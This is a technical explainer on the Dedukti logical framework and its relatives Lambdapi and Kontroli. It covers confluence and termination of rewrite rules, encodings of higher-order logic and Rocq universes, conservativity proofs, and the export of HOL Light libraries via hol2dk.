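One plus one is written add (s 0) (s 0). The second rule turns this into s (add 0 (s 0)), and the first turns that into s (s 0), which is 2.

To state the result as a theorem, declare a proposition eq m n for each pair of numbers, and one axiom:

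```
refl : Πn:Nat. Prf (eq n n)
```

The term refl (s (s 0)) proves that 2 = 2 by the application rule. Dedukti also accepts it as a proof of eq (add (s 0) (s 0)) (s (s 0)), because the two statements rewrite to the same form, and the proof does not include any steps for the addition.

This works for particular numbers but not always for variables. If y is a variable, add 0 y rewrites to y, but add y 0 matches neither rule, so `refl` does not prove that y + 0 = y. One can prove it by induction, or add the rule add x 0 ↪ x. *The New Rewriting Engine of Dedukti* (Hondet and Blanqui, 2020) uses this kind of rule to show how Dedukti differs from languages such as OCaml and Haskell. In Dedukti, several rules may match the same term, and the rules have no fixed order.

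### What the rules must satisfy

When several rules match, the choice between them should not affect the result. A set of rules is confluent if, whenever a term can rewrite in two ways, both results can rewrite to a common term. Adding the extra rule for addition keeps the set confluent. For example, the new rule rewrites add (s x) 0 directly to s x, while an old rule rewrites it to s (add x 0), which then rewrites to s x.

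Without confluence, rules that look harmless individually can prove a falsehood together. Let top be a true proposition with a proof tt, let bot be a false one, and declare a type T with two rules:

```
T ↪ Prf top → Prf top
T ↪ Prf top → Prf bot
```

The function λx:Prf top. x has the type on the first line. By conversion it also has type T, and therefore the type on the second line. Applying it to tt gives a proof of bot. A program that always tried the first rule would never take that last step, so non-confluent rules can also cause unexplained rejections. Blanqui and Vaishnav warn that Dedukti may then fail to recognise a correctly typed term.

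Assaf, Burel and colleagues explain in *Dedukti* (2023) why confluence prevents this. When the rules are confluent, two equal function types have equal input types and equal output types. In the example, Prf top would therefore have to equal Prf bot. The same property gives each term only one type, up to conversion.

*Type safety of rewrite rules in dependent types* (Blanqui, 2020) gives a simple sufficient test for confluence. Rules are confluent together with β-reduction if their left sides consist of constants applied to variables and to other such terms, no variable occurs twice on a left side, and no two left sides overlap. The two original rules for addition pass this test, as do ordinary function definitions in Haskell or Rocq.

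A rule with a function on its left side can stop matching a term once the term is β-reduced. Assaf and colleagues give the example of a rule for differentiating sin (f x), whose left side is D (λx. sin (f x)). The term D (λx. sin ((λy. y) x)) matches, with the identity function for f. But β-reduction turns the term into D (λx. sin x), where the argument of sin is no longer an application, so the rule doesn't match. Saillard (2015), in *Rewriting Modulo β in the λΠ-Calculus Modulo*, solves this by matching up to β-reduction, so the rule still applies with f as the identity.

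Rules must also preserve types, so that rewriting a term never changes its type. Both sides of a rule must have the same type under every assignment of types to the variables that makes the left side well typed, not just under one. Blanqui's counterexample is the rule f (x y) ↪ y, where f has type B → B. If x has type B → B and y has type B, both sides have type B. But if x has type A → B and y has type A, the left side still has type B while the right side has type A. If A and B are types of proofs, the rule turns a proof of one proposition into a proof of another. Dedukti rules out this particular left side by restricting where variables may occur.

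A stricter test would require the left side to be well-typed as it stands, but this rejects useful rules. Take a function `tail` that removes the first element of a list, where `cons m a l` puts the element a in front of a list l of length m:

```
tail n (cons m a l) ↪ l
```

The term `tail n` takes a list of length n + 1, and `cons m a l` has length m + 1, so the left side is well-typed only if m and n are equal. Using n in both places would fix the types, but the repeated variable makes confluence hard to prove. Dedukti accepts the version with m because it infers that Vec (s n) must equal Vec (s m) in any well-typed use, and since neither Vec nor s has rewrite rules, n must equal m. Blanqui's newer test converts all such equations into temporary rewrite rules and uses them to check the right side. It can approve the rule for function application in an encoding of the simply typed λ-calculus,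 which an earlier version of Dedukti could not do.

The remaining condition is termination, because if rewriting can go on forever, so can the check. Some untyped terms β-reduce forever, so termination can hold only for typed terms. Proving termination requires showing that rewriting preserves types, which follows from confluence and a test on each rule. Assaf and colleagues put confluence first because the other proofs build on it.

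No algorithm can decide any of these three properties for every set of rules. Dedukti and its interactive relative Lambdapi therefore test some of them and leave the rest to the user, according to the manuals on OCaml's *dedukti* page and in Lambdapi's *Commands*:

| Property | Dedukti 2.7 | Lambdapi |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of types | Tests each rule and refuses those that fail | Tests each rule and refuses those that fail |
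| Confluence | Optional external checker | Warns about some conflicting overlaps; optional external checker |
| Termination | No check | Optional external checker |
| Injectivity, where the user declares it | No check | No check |

Declaring a function injective means asserting that equal outputs come from equal inputs, as with s above. Dedukti relies on this when it checks that later rules preserve types, so a false declaration can undermine that check. Auditors should therefore read these declarations too.

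An external confluence checker prints YES, NO or MAYBE. Lambdapi's *Command line interface* mentions that the command `echo MAYBE`, which prints MAYBE for any set of rules, counts as a valid checker. Anyone who reports a successful check should therefore name the program and give its output. Lambdapi's built-in warnings do not establish whether the rules are confluent either. In February 2024 a user reported on Deducteam's *Issues* page that the test behind these warnings was unsound when it took types into account, and the report was still open that May.

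Some published encodings do not meet the conditions. *Impredicativity, Cumulativity and Product Covariance in Dedukti* (Felicissimo and Winterhalter, 2024) compares its encoding with four earlier ones and marks three of those as not confluent.

### A rule that proves everything

A set of rules can pass the test for types, be confluent, and still contradict itself. Add two propositions to the theory of implication, with one new rule:

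```
bot : Prop
c   : Prop
Prf c ↪ (Prf c → Prf bot)
```

If bot stands for falsehood, the right side is the type of proofs that c is false. The rule therefore identifies c with its own negation, much as in the liar paradox. Now consider the function

```
δ = λx:Prf c. x x
```

which applies its input to itself. The variable x has type Prf c, and by conversion it also has type Prf c → Prf bot. It can therefore take x as an input, and x x has type Prf bot. This gives δ the type Prf c → Prf bot. By the same rule, read backwards, δ also has type Prf c, so δ can be its own input. The term δ δ then has type Prf bot, and falsehood has a proof.

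Dedukti is right to accept δ δ, because the user declared that Prf c and Prf c → Prf bot are the same type, and bot is a theorem in that theory. The rule passes both tests, since both its sides have type Type and its left side overlaps with no other. Only termination fails, because Prf c rewrites to a type that contains Prf c, and δ δ β-reduces to itself. The check can still finish because each step above uses the rule only once, but a checker that always rewrote Prf c as far as possible would never finish.

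One could get the same contradiction from two axioms:

```
fold   : (Prf c → Prf bot) → Prf c
unfold : Prf c → (Prf c → Prf bot)
```

Let ε be λx:Prf c. unfold x x. Then ε (fold ε) proves bot. The rewrite rule is as powerful as these axioms but harder to spot. A reviewer who searched the second proof for axioms would find `fold` and `unfold`, but δ δ mentions neither an axiom nor the rule. *The Rewster* (2024), which adds rewrite rules to Rocq, notes that a bad axiom can only make the logic inconsistent, while a bad rule can also break preservation of types.

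Meeting all three conditions would still not make a theory consistent. Suppose the rule for c is gone and someone declares instead

```
Prf bot ↪ Πa:Prop. Prf a → Prf a
```

This rule terminates, preserves types and doesn't conflict with other rules, but it makes λa:Prop. λp:Prf a. p a proof of bot. Dedukti treats bot as just a name, and the rule gives that name the meaning of a true statement. These conditions make the checker's results reliable for a given theory. Showing that the theory matches Lean's logic, or any other, requires a separate proof about the encoding.

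Prf must accept rewrite rules because the theory needs one for implication, and Dedukti lets users add rules for such a constant at any later point. A hostile proof file could therefore contain its own rule for Prf c and, with it, a short proof of any theorem. Reviewing only the encoding would miss this, so the audit of a translated proof has to cover its rewrite rules as well as its undefined constants.

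### Dedukti, Lambdapi and Kontroli

Mathieu Boespflug wrote the first version of Dedukti in Haskell in 2011, as part of a PhD at the École Polytechnique (Ushakov, 2025, *Dedukti and Lambdapi*). The name is Esperanto for "to deduce". The Deducteam research group, formed at the French institute Inria later that year, has developed the program since then, including a rewrite in OCaml in 2012.

Early versions of Dedukti checked a proof by translating its file into a program and running that program. An older version generated Haskell, which took 45 seconds to compile for a basic Rocq logic module and 0.4 seconds to run. The version Saillard described in 2013 generated Lua and took 0.4 seconds in total for the same module, but it added a Lua compiler to the trusted base. Dedukti now does the rewriting in its own kernel.

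Early versions also had a soundness problem. According to Saillard's thesis slides, Dedukti did not test whether rules preserved types, and could give incorrect results if a rule did not. The thesis work led to the present test.

Lambdapi, first released in 2018, is a newer implementation in which people can also write proofs interactively, with tactics. Its rewriting engine, which Hondet and Blanqui describe, compiles the rules into decision trees. Suppose one rule has the left side f (c (c x)) a and another has f x b. Given the term f (c (c e)) b, a simple program would check the whole first argument before finding that b does not match a. A decision tree looks at the second argument first and drops the first rule after one comparison. This makes matching faster but adds code that must be trusted, because an error in matching could make two different types look equal. Lambdapi also has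 experimental features. One lets users write rules for guessing missing parts of a term, and Lambdapi performs no sanity check on those rules. Dedukti is the more conservative choice for a re-check, and its manual says that developers still use it for moving proofs between systems.

*Safe, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber 2021) presents Kontroli, the smallest of the three, which is a rewrite of part of Dedukti in Rust. Its kernel has 663 lines of code, compared with 3,470 in Dedukti's and 396 in HOL Light's. Much of the reduction from Dedukti comes from leaving out features. For example, Kontroli does not support rewrite rules with functions on the left-hand side, so it could not check proofs from Rocq, whose encoding uses them.

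Färber timed Dedukti and Kontroli on proofs from five systems, including 2.5 gigabytes from Isabelle and 15.4 gigabytes from the automated prover Zenon. Kontroli was faster on all five, and took 62% of Dedukti's time on the Zenon proofs. It can also check several theorems at once. On the Isabelle proofs, using eight threads cut the total time from 306 seconds to 120, and the type-checking time from 219 seconds to 33. Much of the remaining time was spent reading the file.

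Running Kontroli after Dedukti guards against coding errors in either checker, within the fragment that both support. But the two are not fully independent. Färber modelled Kontroli's data structures on Dedukti's and thanks Dedukti's developers for explaining its inner workings, so both checkers could contain the same design mistake.

None of the papers or manuals for these programs reports a machine-checked proof that the code is correct. The Rust compiler rules out many memory errors and unsafe interactions between threads in Kontroli, but it can't ensure that Kontroli applies the typing rules correctly. Saillard's 2015 thesis proves that type checking works under the conditions above, but its proofs are on paper and cover the calculus and the algorithm rather than the code. Someone who re-checks a Lean proof in Dedukti therefore trusts a few thousand lines of unverified OCaml, the OCaml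 compiler, and the rules of the encoding.

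## Writing a source logic as a Dedukti theory

Dedukti has no built-in connectives. Someone has to write constants and rewrite rules for each source logic, and these determine what "implies" and "for all" mean. This encoding serves the same purpose as the built-in inference rules in the kernel of Lean or HOL Light. Re-checking a proof in Dedukti therefore replaces the original kernel with the encoding in the trusted base.

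As an earlier rule for `bot` showed, rules can pass every test and still make a falsehood provable. Swapping two letters in the rule for implication is enough:

```
Prf (imp a b) ↪ Prf b → Prf a
```

Under this rule, a function that ignores its input and returns a proof of something true counts as a proof of "true implies false". To find the mistake, someone has to compare the encoding with the logic it is supposed to represent.

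### Simple type theory

Simple type theory, also called higher-order logic, is the logic of HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. Its users can quantify over numbers, over functions and over propositions. The core of it takes nine constants and four rules, adapted here from Blanqui, Dowek and colleagues (2023), in *A Modular Construction of Type Theories*:

```
Set  : Type
El   : Set → Type
Prop : Type
Prf  : Prop → Type
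nat  : Set
o    : Set
fun  : Set → Set → Set
imp  : Prop → Prop → Prop
all  : Πa:Set. (El a → Prop) → Prop

El o          ↪ Prop
El (fun a b)  ↪ El a → El b
Prf (imp p q) ↪ Prf p → Prf q
Prf (all a p) ↪ Πx:El a. Prf (p x)
```

The members of `Set` are codes that name types. `El` maps each code to the Dedukti type it names. For example, `nat` is a code, and `El nat` is the type of numbers. The code `o` names the type of propositions, and `fun a b` names the type of functions from `a` to `b`. Under the last rule, a proof of "for all x in `a`, `p x`" is a function that takes any x in `a` and returns a proof of `p x`.

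The quantifier needs codes because its first input is the type that x ranges over, and a Dedukti function can take a code as input but not an arbitrary type. A second reason, given by Blanqui and colleagues, is that a quantifier over all Dedukti types would also range over types of proofs, which not every logic allows.

With this theory one can state inside the logic that every proposition implies itself, as all o (λp:Prop. imp p p). Dedukti unfolds the type of its proofs like this:

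```
Prf (all o (λp:Prop. imp p p))
  ↪ Πp:El o. Prf ((λp:Prop. imp p p) p)
  ↪ Πp:Prop. Prf (imp p p)
  ↪ Πp:Prop. Prf p → Prf p
```

The middle step combines the rule for `o` with a β-reduction. The term λp:Prop. λh:Prf p. h has the final type, so it is a proof. The earlier Dedukti version of `tauto` had the same proof term, but its "for all" was Dedukti's own Π. Here the whole statement is a proposition of the source logic, so it can appear inside a larger proposition. Removing `o`, `fun` and their two rules leaves ordinary predicate logic, which does not allow quantifying over propositions or functions.

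*Translating HOL to Dedukti* (Assaf and Burel, 2015) compares this style of encoding with the older one in LF. LF has no rewrite rule for El (fun a b), so it needs constants `lam` and `app` to build and apply functions, just as it needs `intro` and `elim` for implication. The identity function applied to y becomes app (lam (λx. x)) y, which is equal to y in the source logic but not in LF. Proofs then have to spell out such equalities, which can make them very long. With the rewrite rule, the same expression is (λx. x) y, which β-reduces to y. *Sharing a Library between Proof Assistants* (2018) calls an encoding shallow if it turns the source logic's functions into Dedukti functions and its typing into Dedukti typing. Dedukti's type checker can then check source terms directly.

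### Pure type systems

Rocq and Lean also have functions that take types as inputs, such as an identity function that works for every type. Logicians describe many such logics with one scheme, called pure type systems. A pure type system has sorts, which are types whose members are types. Many have two: ∗, the sort of ordinary types, and □, the sort that contains ∗. These symbols distinguish them from Dedukti's Type and Kind. Axioms specify which sort belongs to which, here just ∗ : □. Rules specify which function types exist. The rule (s₁, s₂, s₃) means that if A belongs to s₁ and B belongs to s₂, then Πx:A. B belongs to s₃.

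| Rule | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (∗, ∗, ∗) | Ordinary functions | From numbers to numbers |
| (□, ∗, ∗) | Functions that take a type and return a value | The identity function for every type |
| (∗, □, □) | Types that depend on values | Lists of length n |
| (□, □, □) | Functions from types to types | From a type to the type of its lists |

The simply typed λ-calculus has only the rule for ordinary functions. System F adds a rule for functions that take a type and return a value, while LF adds a rule for types that depend on values. The calculus of constructions, on which Rocq's logic builds, has all three rules and a fourth for functions that take a type and return a type.

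*Embedding Pure Type Systems in the lambda-Pi-calculus modulo* gives a recipe for encoding such systems. Each sort s gets a type U of codes and a decoding function ε. Each axiom and each rule then gets one constant and one rewrite rule. For System F the recipe produces this:

```
U∗   : Type        ε∗ : U∗ → Type
U□   : Type        ε□ : U□ → Type
star : U□
func : ΠX:U∗. (ε∗ X → U∗) → U∗
poly : ΠX:U□. (ε□ X → U∗) → U∗

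ε□ star       ↪ U∗
ε∗ (func X Y) ↪ Πx:ε∗ X. ε∗ (Y x)
ε∗ (poly X Y) ↪ Πx:ε□ X. ε∗ (Y x)
```

The type of the general identity function, ΠX:∗. X → X, has the code

```
poly star (λX:U∗. func X (λx:ε∗ X. X))
```

Applying ε∗ to this code gives ΠX:U∗. ε∗ X → ε∗ X, and the identity function becomes λX:U∗. λx:ε∗ X. x. The Dedukti version replaces System F's quantification over all types in ∗ with quantification over their codes, which form the ordinary type U∗.

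The recipe works for every functional pure type system, meaning one where each sort belongs to at most one other sort, and s₁ and s₂ together determine s₃. Cousineau and Dowek also proved that the rewrite rules it produces are always confluent together with β-reduction.

### Rejecting good proofs and accepting bad ones

Write |t| for the Dedukti version of a source term t, and ‖A‖ for the Dedukti type that represents a source type A. A translation can have two properties:

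- It is provability-preserving if, whenever t proves A in the source logic, |t| has type ‖A‖ in Dedukti.
- It is conservative if, whenever any Dedukti term at all has type ‖A‖, some term proves A in the source logic.

Dedukti may reject a valid proof if the translation does not preserve provability, which wastes time and may lead someone to look for a kernel bug that does not exist. When a translation is not conservative, Dedukti may accept a proof of something that the source logic can't prove, which could be false. Someone who re-checks a proof in order to trust it therefore needs the translation to be conservative. Preserving provability is not enough, because an encoding with an axiom that proves everything also preserves provability.

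Cousineau and Dowek call provability preservation "soundness", while Assaf calls it "completeness". Elsewhere in logic, a sound system is one that proves nothing false, so readers may misunderstand what a "sound" encoding guarantees. *Implementation of Two Layers Type Theory in Dedukti* (2021) proves its encoding sound in the sense of preserving provability, but leaves conservativity as a conjecture. In the abstract of their paper on Lean, Blanqui and Vaishnav announce a "typability-preserving translation", which again is provability preservation.

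Conservativity is also relative to the source logic. If that logic contains a contradiction, a conservative encoding of it doesn't remove the contradiction.

The recipe for pure type systems is not obviously conservative. Without `poly` and its rule, the theory above encodes the simply typed λ-calculus, which has no general identity function. Dedukti still accepts λX:U∗. λx:ε∗ X. x, because U∗ is an ordinary type and Dedukti allows functions on it. This function's type does not represent any source type, so the function alone doesn't violate conservativity, but a proof of a source statement can use it. For example, if `nat` is a code for the numbers, applying the function to `nat` gives a function from numbers to numbers. This case is harmless because the result reduces to the identity on numbers, which the source system has.

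*Conservativity of embeddings in the lambda Pi calculus modulo rewriting* (Assaf, 2015) gives a more worrying example. Higher-order logic, written as a pure type system, is consistent. Adding one rule that allows functions that work on all types, such as a general identity function, gives λU⁻, which is inconsistent. The Dedukti encoding of higher-order logic also accepts this identity function, which raises the concern that the encoding may be inconsistent too.

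### Proving the two properties

Provability preservation is the easier property to prove. For each way of building a source term, one checks that the translation has the right type. For a function λx:C. u, where u has type D, one may assume by induction that |u| has type ‖D‖. Dedukti's abstraction rule then gives |λx:C. u| the type Πx:‖C‖. ‖D‖, which the rewrite rules make equal to ‖Πx:C. D‖. For the conversion rule, source types that are equal by computation must stay equal in Dedukti, and they do because a β-reduction in the source becomes a β-reduction in Dedukti.

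To prove conservativity, Cousineau and Dowek translate Dedukti proofs back into the source logic. Their translation drops the decoding functions and turns codes back into the types they stand for. It gives a valid source proof whenever the Dedukti proof is in normal form, meaning that no rewrite rule or β-reduction applies to it. It can fail on other proofs. For example, it turns the identity function applied to `nat` into a term that the simply typed λ-calculus rejects. One has to reduce such a proof to normal form first, so the reduction has to terminate.

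The 2007 proof therefore assumed that reduction in the encoding always terminates. Cousineau and Dowek showed that this assumption implies termination in the source system, and Assaf points out that proving it is at least as hard as proving the source logic consistent. Dowek later proved termination for the encodings of higher-order logic and the calculus of constructions, but the method needs a new mathematical model for each logic.

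Assaf's 2015 proof avoids the assumption by reducing only the parts of a proof that fall outside the source system:

1. Remove the β-redexes (function applications that can still β-reduce) that occur at the level of Kind. Each removal lowers their number, so this always ends.
2. Translate the result back into a slightly larger pure type system. This system has one extra sort, which holds the function types that the source system lacks, such as the type of the general identity function.
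3. Show that a proof of a genuine source statement in the larger system reduces to a proof in the source system. Only reductions that involve the extra sort matter here, and a standard technique due to William Tait shows that they end.

The encoding is therefore conservative for every functional pure type system, even one in which computation may never end. This also settles the worry about λU⁻. In λU⁻, the type of the general identity function belongs to a sort, so other general functions can take that type as an input. In the encoding of higher-order logic, this kind of self-reference cannot arise because the type has no code.

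Termination still matters for running the checker. In 2015 it was an open problem whether every reduction in the encoding terminates when every reduction in the source does. Conservativity does not depend on the answer, so a check that never finishes is a practical problem but cannot cause the checker to accept a false theorem.

### Encoding Rocq's universes

Unlike a pure type system of this kind, Rocq's logic has an infinite series of sorts, called universes, in which Type₀ belongs to Type₁, Type₁ to Type₂, and so on. The simplest encoding would replace them with a single universe that belongs to itself, but this leads to a contradiction known as Girard's paradox. Every Rocq proof would still pass, because the encoding would only remove the distinctions between levels, but any false statement could be proved as well.

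Running the translator on existing libraries would never expose this mistake. *CoqInE* (Boespflug and Burel, 2012) presented a translation of Rocq's logic to Dedukti. Assaf and Burel report that by 2015 the tool handled most of Rocq's features and had translated part of Rocq's standard library. This is evidence that the translation preserves provability, because the library consists of valid proofs. Testing conservativity in the same way would require giving the encoding proofs of false statements.

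Keeping the universes separate brings up another difficulty, called cumulativity. In Rocq, a member of Type₀ is automatically also a member of Type₁. A Dedukti term has only one type, up to conversion, so Assaf, in *Coq à la Tarski*, proposed marking each move to a higher universe explicitly. Let `lift` be the function that does this. The type of functions from A to B, where A and B are in Type₀, now has two codes in Type₁:

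```
lift (func₀ A B)
func₁ (lift A) (lift B)
```

In Rocq they are the same type. If Dedukti treats them as different, it will reject some valid proofs, so the encoding needs rewrite rules that make them equal. The rules Assaf first gave were not confluent. Assaf and three co-authors found confluent rules by 2017, but these need a more complex form of matching.

Functions cause more trouble because Rocq accepts a function from numbers to propositions wherever it expects a function from numbers to Type₀. Assaf's thesis handled this by rewriting such a function f as λx. lift (f x) during translation, but François Thiré later found that this makes the encoding non-conservative. Thiré and Gaspard Férey each designed encodings with a more general lift, but that lift needed rewrite rules with repeated variables, and neither could prove confluence.

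Felicissimo and Winterhalter (2024), in *Impredicativity, Cumulativity and Product Covariance in the Logical Framework Dedukti*, then found an error in the proofs of provability preservation by Assaf, by Assaf with three co-authors, and by Thiré. All three relied on a translation function that was not properly defined. To translate a term t, the function sometimes had to translate a type A obtained from the type of t. Many expressions can represent that type, and the definition did not specify which one to use. A was also not guaranteed to be smaller than t, so the recursion might never end. The error leaves open whether the encodings accept every valid Rocq proof.

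| Encoding of Rocq's universes | Confluence | Provability preservation | Conservativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assaf | Fails | Proof invalid | Fails |
| Assaf, Dowek, Jouannaud and Liu | Proved, with a more complex form of matching | Proof invalid | Not proved |
| Thiré | Not proved | Proof invalid | Conjectured |
| Férey | Not proved | Proved | Conjectured |
| Felicissimo and Winterhalter | Proved | Proved | Proved for a restricted class of terms |

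The second encoding uses more complex matching, which ignores the order and grouping of certain arguments. Adding this matching to Dedukti doubled the size of the kernel, so repairing the encoding meant trusting more checker code.

Felicissimo and Winterhalter need only ordinary matching. Their lift goes up one universe at a time and also takes a list of a function's input types, so it can lift a whole function without rewriting it as λx. lift (f x). They avoid the faulty kind of translation function by first defining the translation from Dedukti to Rocq, which is easy because it only erases the lifts and other annotations. They then prove that every valid Rocq term has a valid Dedukti term that erases to it. The proof is constructive, so it also gives a method for producing the Dedukti term.

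Their conservativity theorem covers only proofs that follow a grammar in which all universe levels are specific numbers. They argue that this is enough because users and automatic translators write only such terms. That argument is fair when the re-checker runs the translator, but if an AI system supplies the Dedukti file directly, the re-checker should first confirm that the proof follows the grammar, which a simple program could do. They also conjecture that Assaf's method would remove the restriction.

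### Theory U and tracing what a proof uses

Separate encodings for every logic make it hard to tell which proofs could work together. The constants for simple type theory above belong to a larger theory called U, which Blanqui and colleagues designed to hold many logics at once. It adds one feature at a time, each with its own small group of constants and rules. For example, these rules define falsehood and "and":

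```
Prf bot       ↪ Πz:Prop. Prf z
Prf (and p q) ↪ Πz:Prop. (Prf p → Prf q → Prf z) → Prf z
```

A proof of falsehood would be a function that proves any proposition z. The earlier rule that made falsehood provable is U's rule for truth. It has Prf a → Prf a where the rule for falsehood has Prf z. A proof of "p and q" is a function that proves any z that follows from p and q together.

Selecting different parts of U gives predicate logic, simple type theory, the calculus of constructions and several variants of them. U includes both constructive and classical logic, so one can see whether a proof needs a classical principle such as the excluded middle, under which every proposition is either true or false.

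Blanqui and colleagues prove that if a proof in U uses only the symbols of one of these sub-theories, it is a proof in that sub-theory. This isn't obvious, because proof terms don't record which rewrite rules Dedukti used to compare types. A proof written entirely in the symbols of predicate logic might still need a rule from the calculus of constructions. Confluence rules this out because equal types reduce to a common form, and the rules of a properly chosen sub-theory are enough to reach that form and never introduce a symbol from outside it.

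An auditor can therefore list the symbols in a proof, its statement and the definitions they use, and see which features the proof depends on. This helps when combining proofs from different systems, because features that are safe separately may be inconsistent together, as LMF's *Various subjects on proof system interoperability* warns. The theorem does not establish that a sub-theory matches the logic it is named after, which still requires a conservativity proof for that sub-theory.

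### A checklist for judging an encoding

Before relying on an encoding, a reviewer should ask:

1. Which logic does it encode, and is that the logic the proof assistant implements? Felicissimo and Winterhalter's encoding covers Rocq's universes, but not its inductive types (such as the natural numbers with their induction principle) or definitions that work at several universe levels.
2. Is there a proof of conservativity, and does it cover every Dedukti term or only some?
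3. Are the rules in the file the same as the rules in the paper, and has someone proved that they are confluent and preserve types?
4. Who has examined the proofs, and has anyone tried to build on them? Three specialists reviewed Assaf's thesis, including John Harrison, who created HOL Light. The faults in its treatment of universes came to light when other researchers set out to improve the encoding.
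5. Which of the proofs has a machine checked?

Felicissimo and Winterhalter's encoding has been verified partly by machine and partly by hand. Lambdapi checked the types of all the constants and confirmed that all but five of the rewrite rules preserve types. The other five do so only when the universe levels are specific numbers, which they proved by hand. Part of the confluence proof needs a subset of the rules to terminate. AProVE found a termination proof, and CeTA, a formally verified checker, confirmed it. Two more programs examined the places where rules in that subset overlap. The theorems on provability preservation and conservativity have only written proofs, like those of Cousineau and Dowek and of Assaf.

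Tools can now check some translation theorems in full. *Formalizing Representation Theorems for a Logical Framework with Rewriting* (Traversié and Rabe, 2025) presents TranslationTemplates, a program for translations from one Dedukti theory to another. The user specifies how to translate each constant, and the program checks a finite list of conditions. If they hold, a general theorem guarantees that the translation preserves typing for every term, and therefore provability, so no separate proof is needed for each translation. Both theories must already be in Dedukti, so the method does not cover the step from Lean's or Rocq's own logic into Dedukti, or the proof that this step is conservative.

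## Translating proofs from higher-order logic and moving them to other systems

Translation through Dedukti has worked on whole libraries of higher-order logic proofs. The encoding of higher-order logic in Dedukti is small, and Assaf and Burel could draw on earlier proofs that such an encoding is conservative. The hard part is obtaining the proofs, because HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle follow Milner's LCF design and normally don't keep them. Someone first has to make the kernel record each step.

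### Recording the proofs and making them smaller

Blanqui (2024), in *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq*, presents hol2dk, a tool that patches HOL Light to record its proofs. The patched kernel numbers every theorem. Whenever a rule creates a theorem, the kernel writes the rule's name and the numbers of the theorems it used to disk. HOL Light took 1 minute 14 seconds to check its base library without recording and 2 minutes 9 seconds with it. A mistake in the patch should not let a false theorem through, because the next checker checks the recorded steps from scratch. But such a mistake could still attach a proof to the wrong statement, so the reader has to compare statements here too.

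The recordings are huge because HOL Light's ten rules are so basic. The only symbol they mention is equality, and HOL Light defines everything else from it. For example, "p and q" means that two functions are equal:

```
(λf. f p q) = (λf. f ⊤ ⊤)
```

Here ⊤ is the true proposition. Deriving p from "p and q" therefore takes several kernel steps, as does renaming a bound variable. The base library has 2,834 named theorems, and its recording contains 14.3 million steps and takes up 5.5 gigabytes.

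Blanqui reduced the number of proof steps in three ways. The tool now records some common derived rules, such as the one that gets p from "p and q", as single steps, which brings the total down to 8.5 million. It then removes detours. If a proof combines proofs of p and q into a proof of "p and q" and then immediately extracts p, the tool uses the original proof of p instead. Finally, it deletes all steps that no named theorem depends on, many of which come from tactics that failed. This leaves 3.4 million steps.

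These savings slightly change what the re-check covers. The Dedukti theory has to declare constants for the derived rules of "and", "or" and "there exists", so a reviewer must either trust those constants or export the longer proofs, which hol2dk can also do. The re-check also skips the deleted steps. The theorems don't depend on them, but the re-check would miss a kernel bug that affected only those steps.

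### Transitivity of equality, step by step

If x = y and y = z, then x = z. HOL Light has a rule for this called TRANS, and its reference page, HOL Light's *TRANS*, gives this example:

```
x = 1 ⊢ x = 1        ⊢ 1 = SUC 0
--------------------------------- TRANS
        x = 1 ⊢ x = SUC 0
```

Assumptions are on the left of ⊢, and SUC 0 is the number after 0. The recording contains only the rule's name and the numbers of the two theorems above the line.

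According to Blanqui, HOL Light has TRANS as a basic rule only for speed, because the other rules can derive it. The Dedukti theory therefore needs no constant for it. Three other constants are enough, shown here without some of their inputs:

```
REFL    : Πt. Prf (eq t t)
MK_COMB : Prf (eq s t) → Prf (eq u v) → Prf (eq (s u) (t v))
EQ_MP   : Prf (eq p q) → Prf p → Prf q
```

`MK_COMB` says that equal functions applied to equal inputs give equal results. `EQ_MP` turns a proof of one proposition into a proof of any proposition equal to it. Let h1 be a proof that x = y and h2 a proof that y = z. The types of the constants then allow this derivation:

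1. `eq x` is a function that takes a value and returns the proposition that x equals it. `REFL (eq x)` proves that this function equals itself.
2. `MK_COMB (REFL (eq x)) h2` applies the function to y on one side and z on the other. It proves that the propositions "x = y" and "x = z" are equal.
3. `EQ_MP (MK_COMB (REFL (eq x)) h2) h1` uses this equality to turn the proof of x = y into a proof of x = z.

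Lambdapi can fill in the missing inputs, but a Dedukti file has to spell them out:

```
EQ_MP (eq a x y) (eq a x z)
  (MK_COMB a bool (eq a x) (eq a x) y z
     (REFL (fun a bool) (eq a x)) h2)
  h1
```

Here `a` is the code for the type of x, y and z, and `bool` is the code for the type of propositions. In HOL Light's example, z is SUC 0, h2 is the proof that 1 = SUC 0, and the assumption x = 1 becomes h1, an input to the whole term.

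Some HOL Light rules get simpler in Dedukti. HOL Light needs a rule for β-reduction, but Dedukti β-reduces while comparing types, so `REFL` is enough. Two other rules need axioms that make functions equal if they give equal outputs for every input, and propositions equal if they imply each other.

Variables are harder to translate than rules. In HOL Light, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. Dedukti would treat them as the same, so hol2dk renames one. A bug in the renaming could change a statement, as in the earlier example where a + b = b + a became x + x = x + x. HOL Light also assumes that every type has at least one member, and some proofs rely on this implicitly. hol2dk makes the assumption explicit with an axiom, `el`, that supplies a member of any type. The axiom is harmless in higher-order logic but would be a contradiction in Rocq, because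 a false proposition there is a type with no members.

### How much has been translated

In 2015, Assaf and Burel translated the standard library of OpenTheory, a format for sharing proofs among HOL systems, into Dedukti. Their tool, Holide, took 40.3 seconds to translate the library, and Dedukti took 21.6 seconds to check it, compared with about 5 seconds for OpenTheory's own check. The compressed files grew from 1.7 to 5.9 megabytes. Dedukti accepted all eleven of the library's packages, which cover subjects such as lists, sets and real numbers. But when one package used a definition or theorem from another, the translated file had no link to the original. Dedukti therefore checked each package separately, and the run did not confirm that they fit together.

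HOL Light's own libraries are far larger. Multivariate, its library of real and complex analysis, has more than 20,000 theorems. The hol2dk manual, *Export HOL-Light proofs to Dedukti, Lambdapi and Rocq*, gives these figures for a machine with 32 processors and 128 gigabytes of memory:

| | Base library | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof steps | 3 million | 85 million |
| Time to check and record in HOL Light | 4 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
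| Size of the recording | 3 GB | 135 GB |
| Time to translate to Lambdapi and then Rocq | 77 seconds | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| Size of the Rocq files | 1 GB | 91 GB |
| Time to check in Rocq | 10 minutes | 21 hours |
| Time to check in Dedukti | 4 minutes | None reported |

The last row matters for anyone who wants to use Dedukti as the second checker. hol2dk produces a single large file for Dedukti, and its newer commands for parallel work do not support Dedukti yet. Lambdapi can check the files it receives, but this step is optional and slow, taking 51 minutes for the base library. Lambdapi can also convert files to Rocq's syntax without checking them. So Multivariate shows that the translation can handle a very large library, but Rocq was the program that re-checked it.

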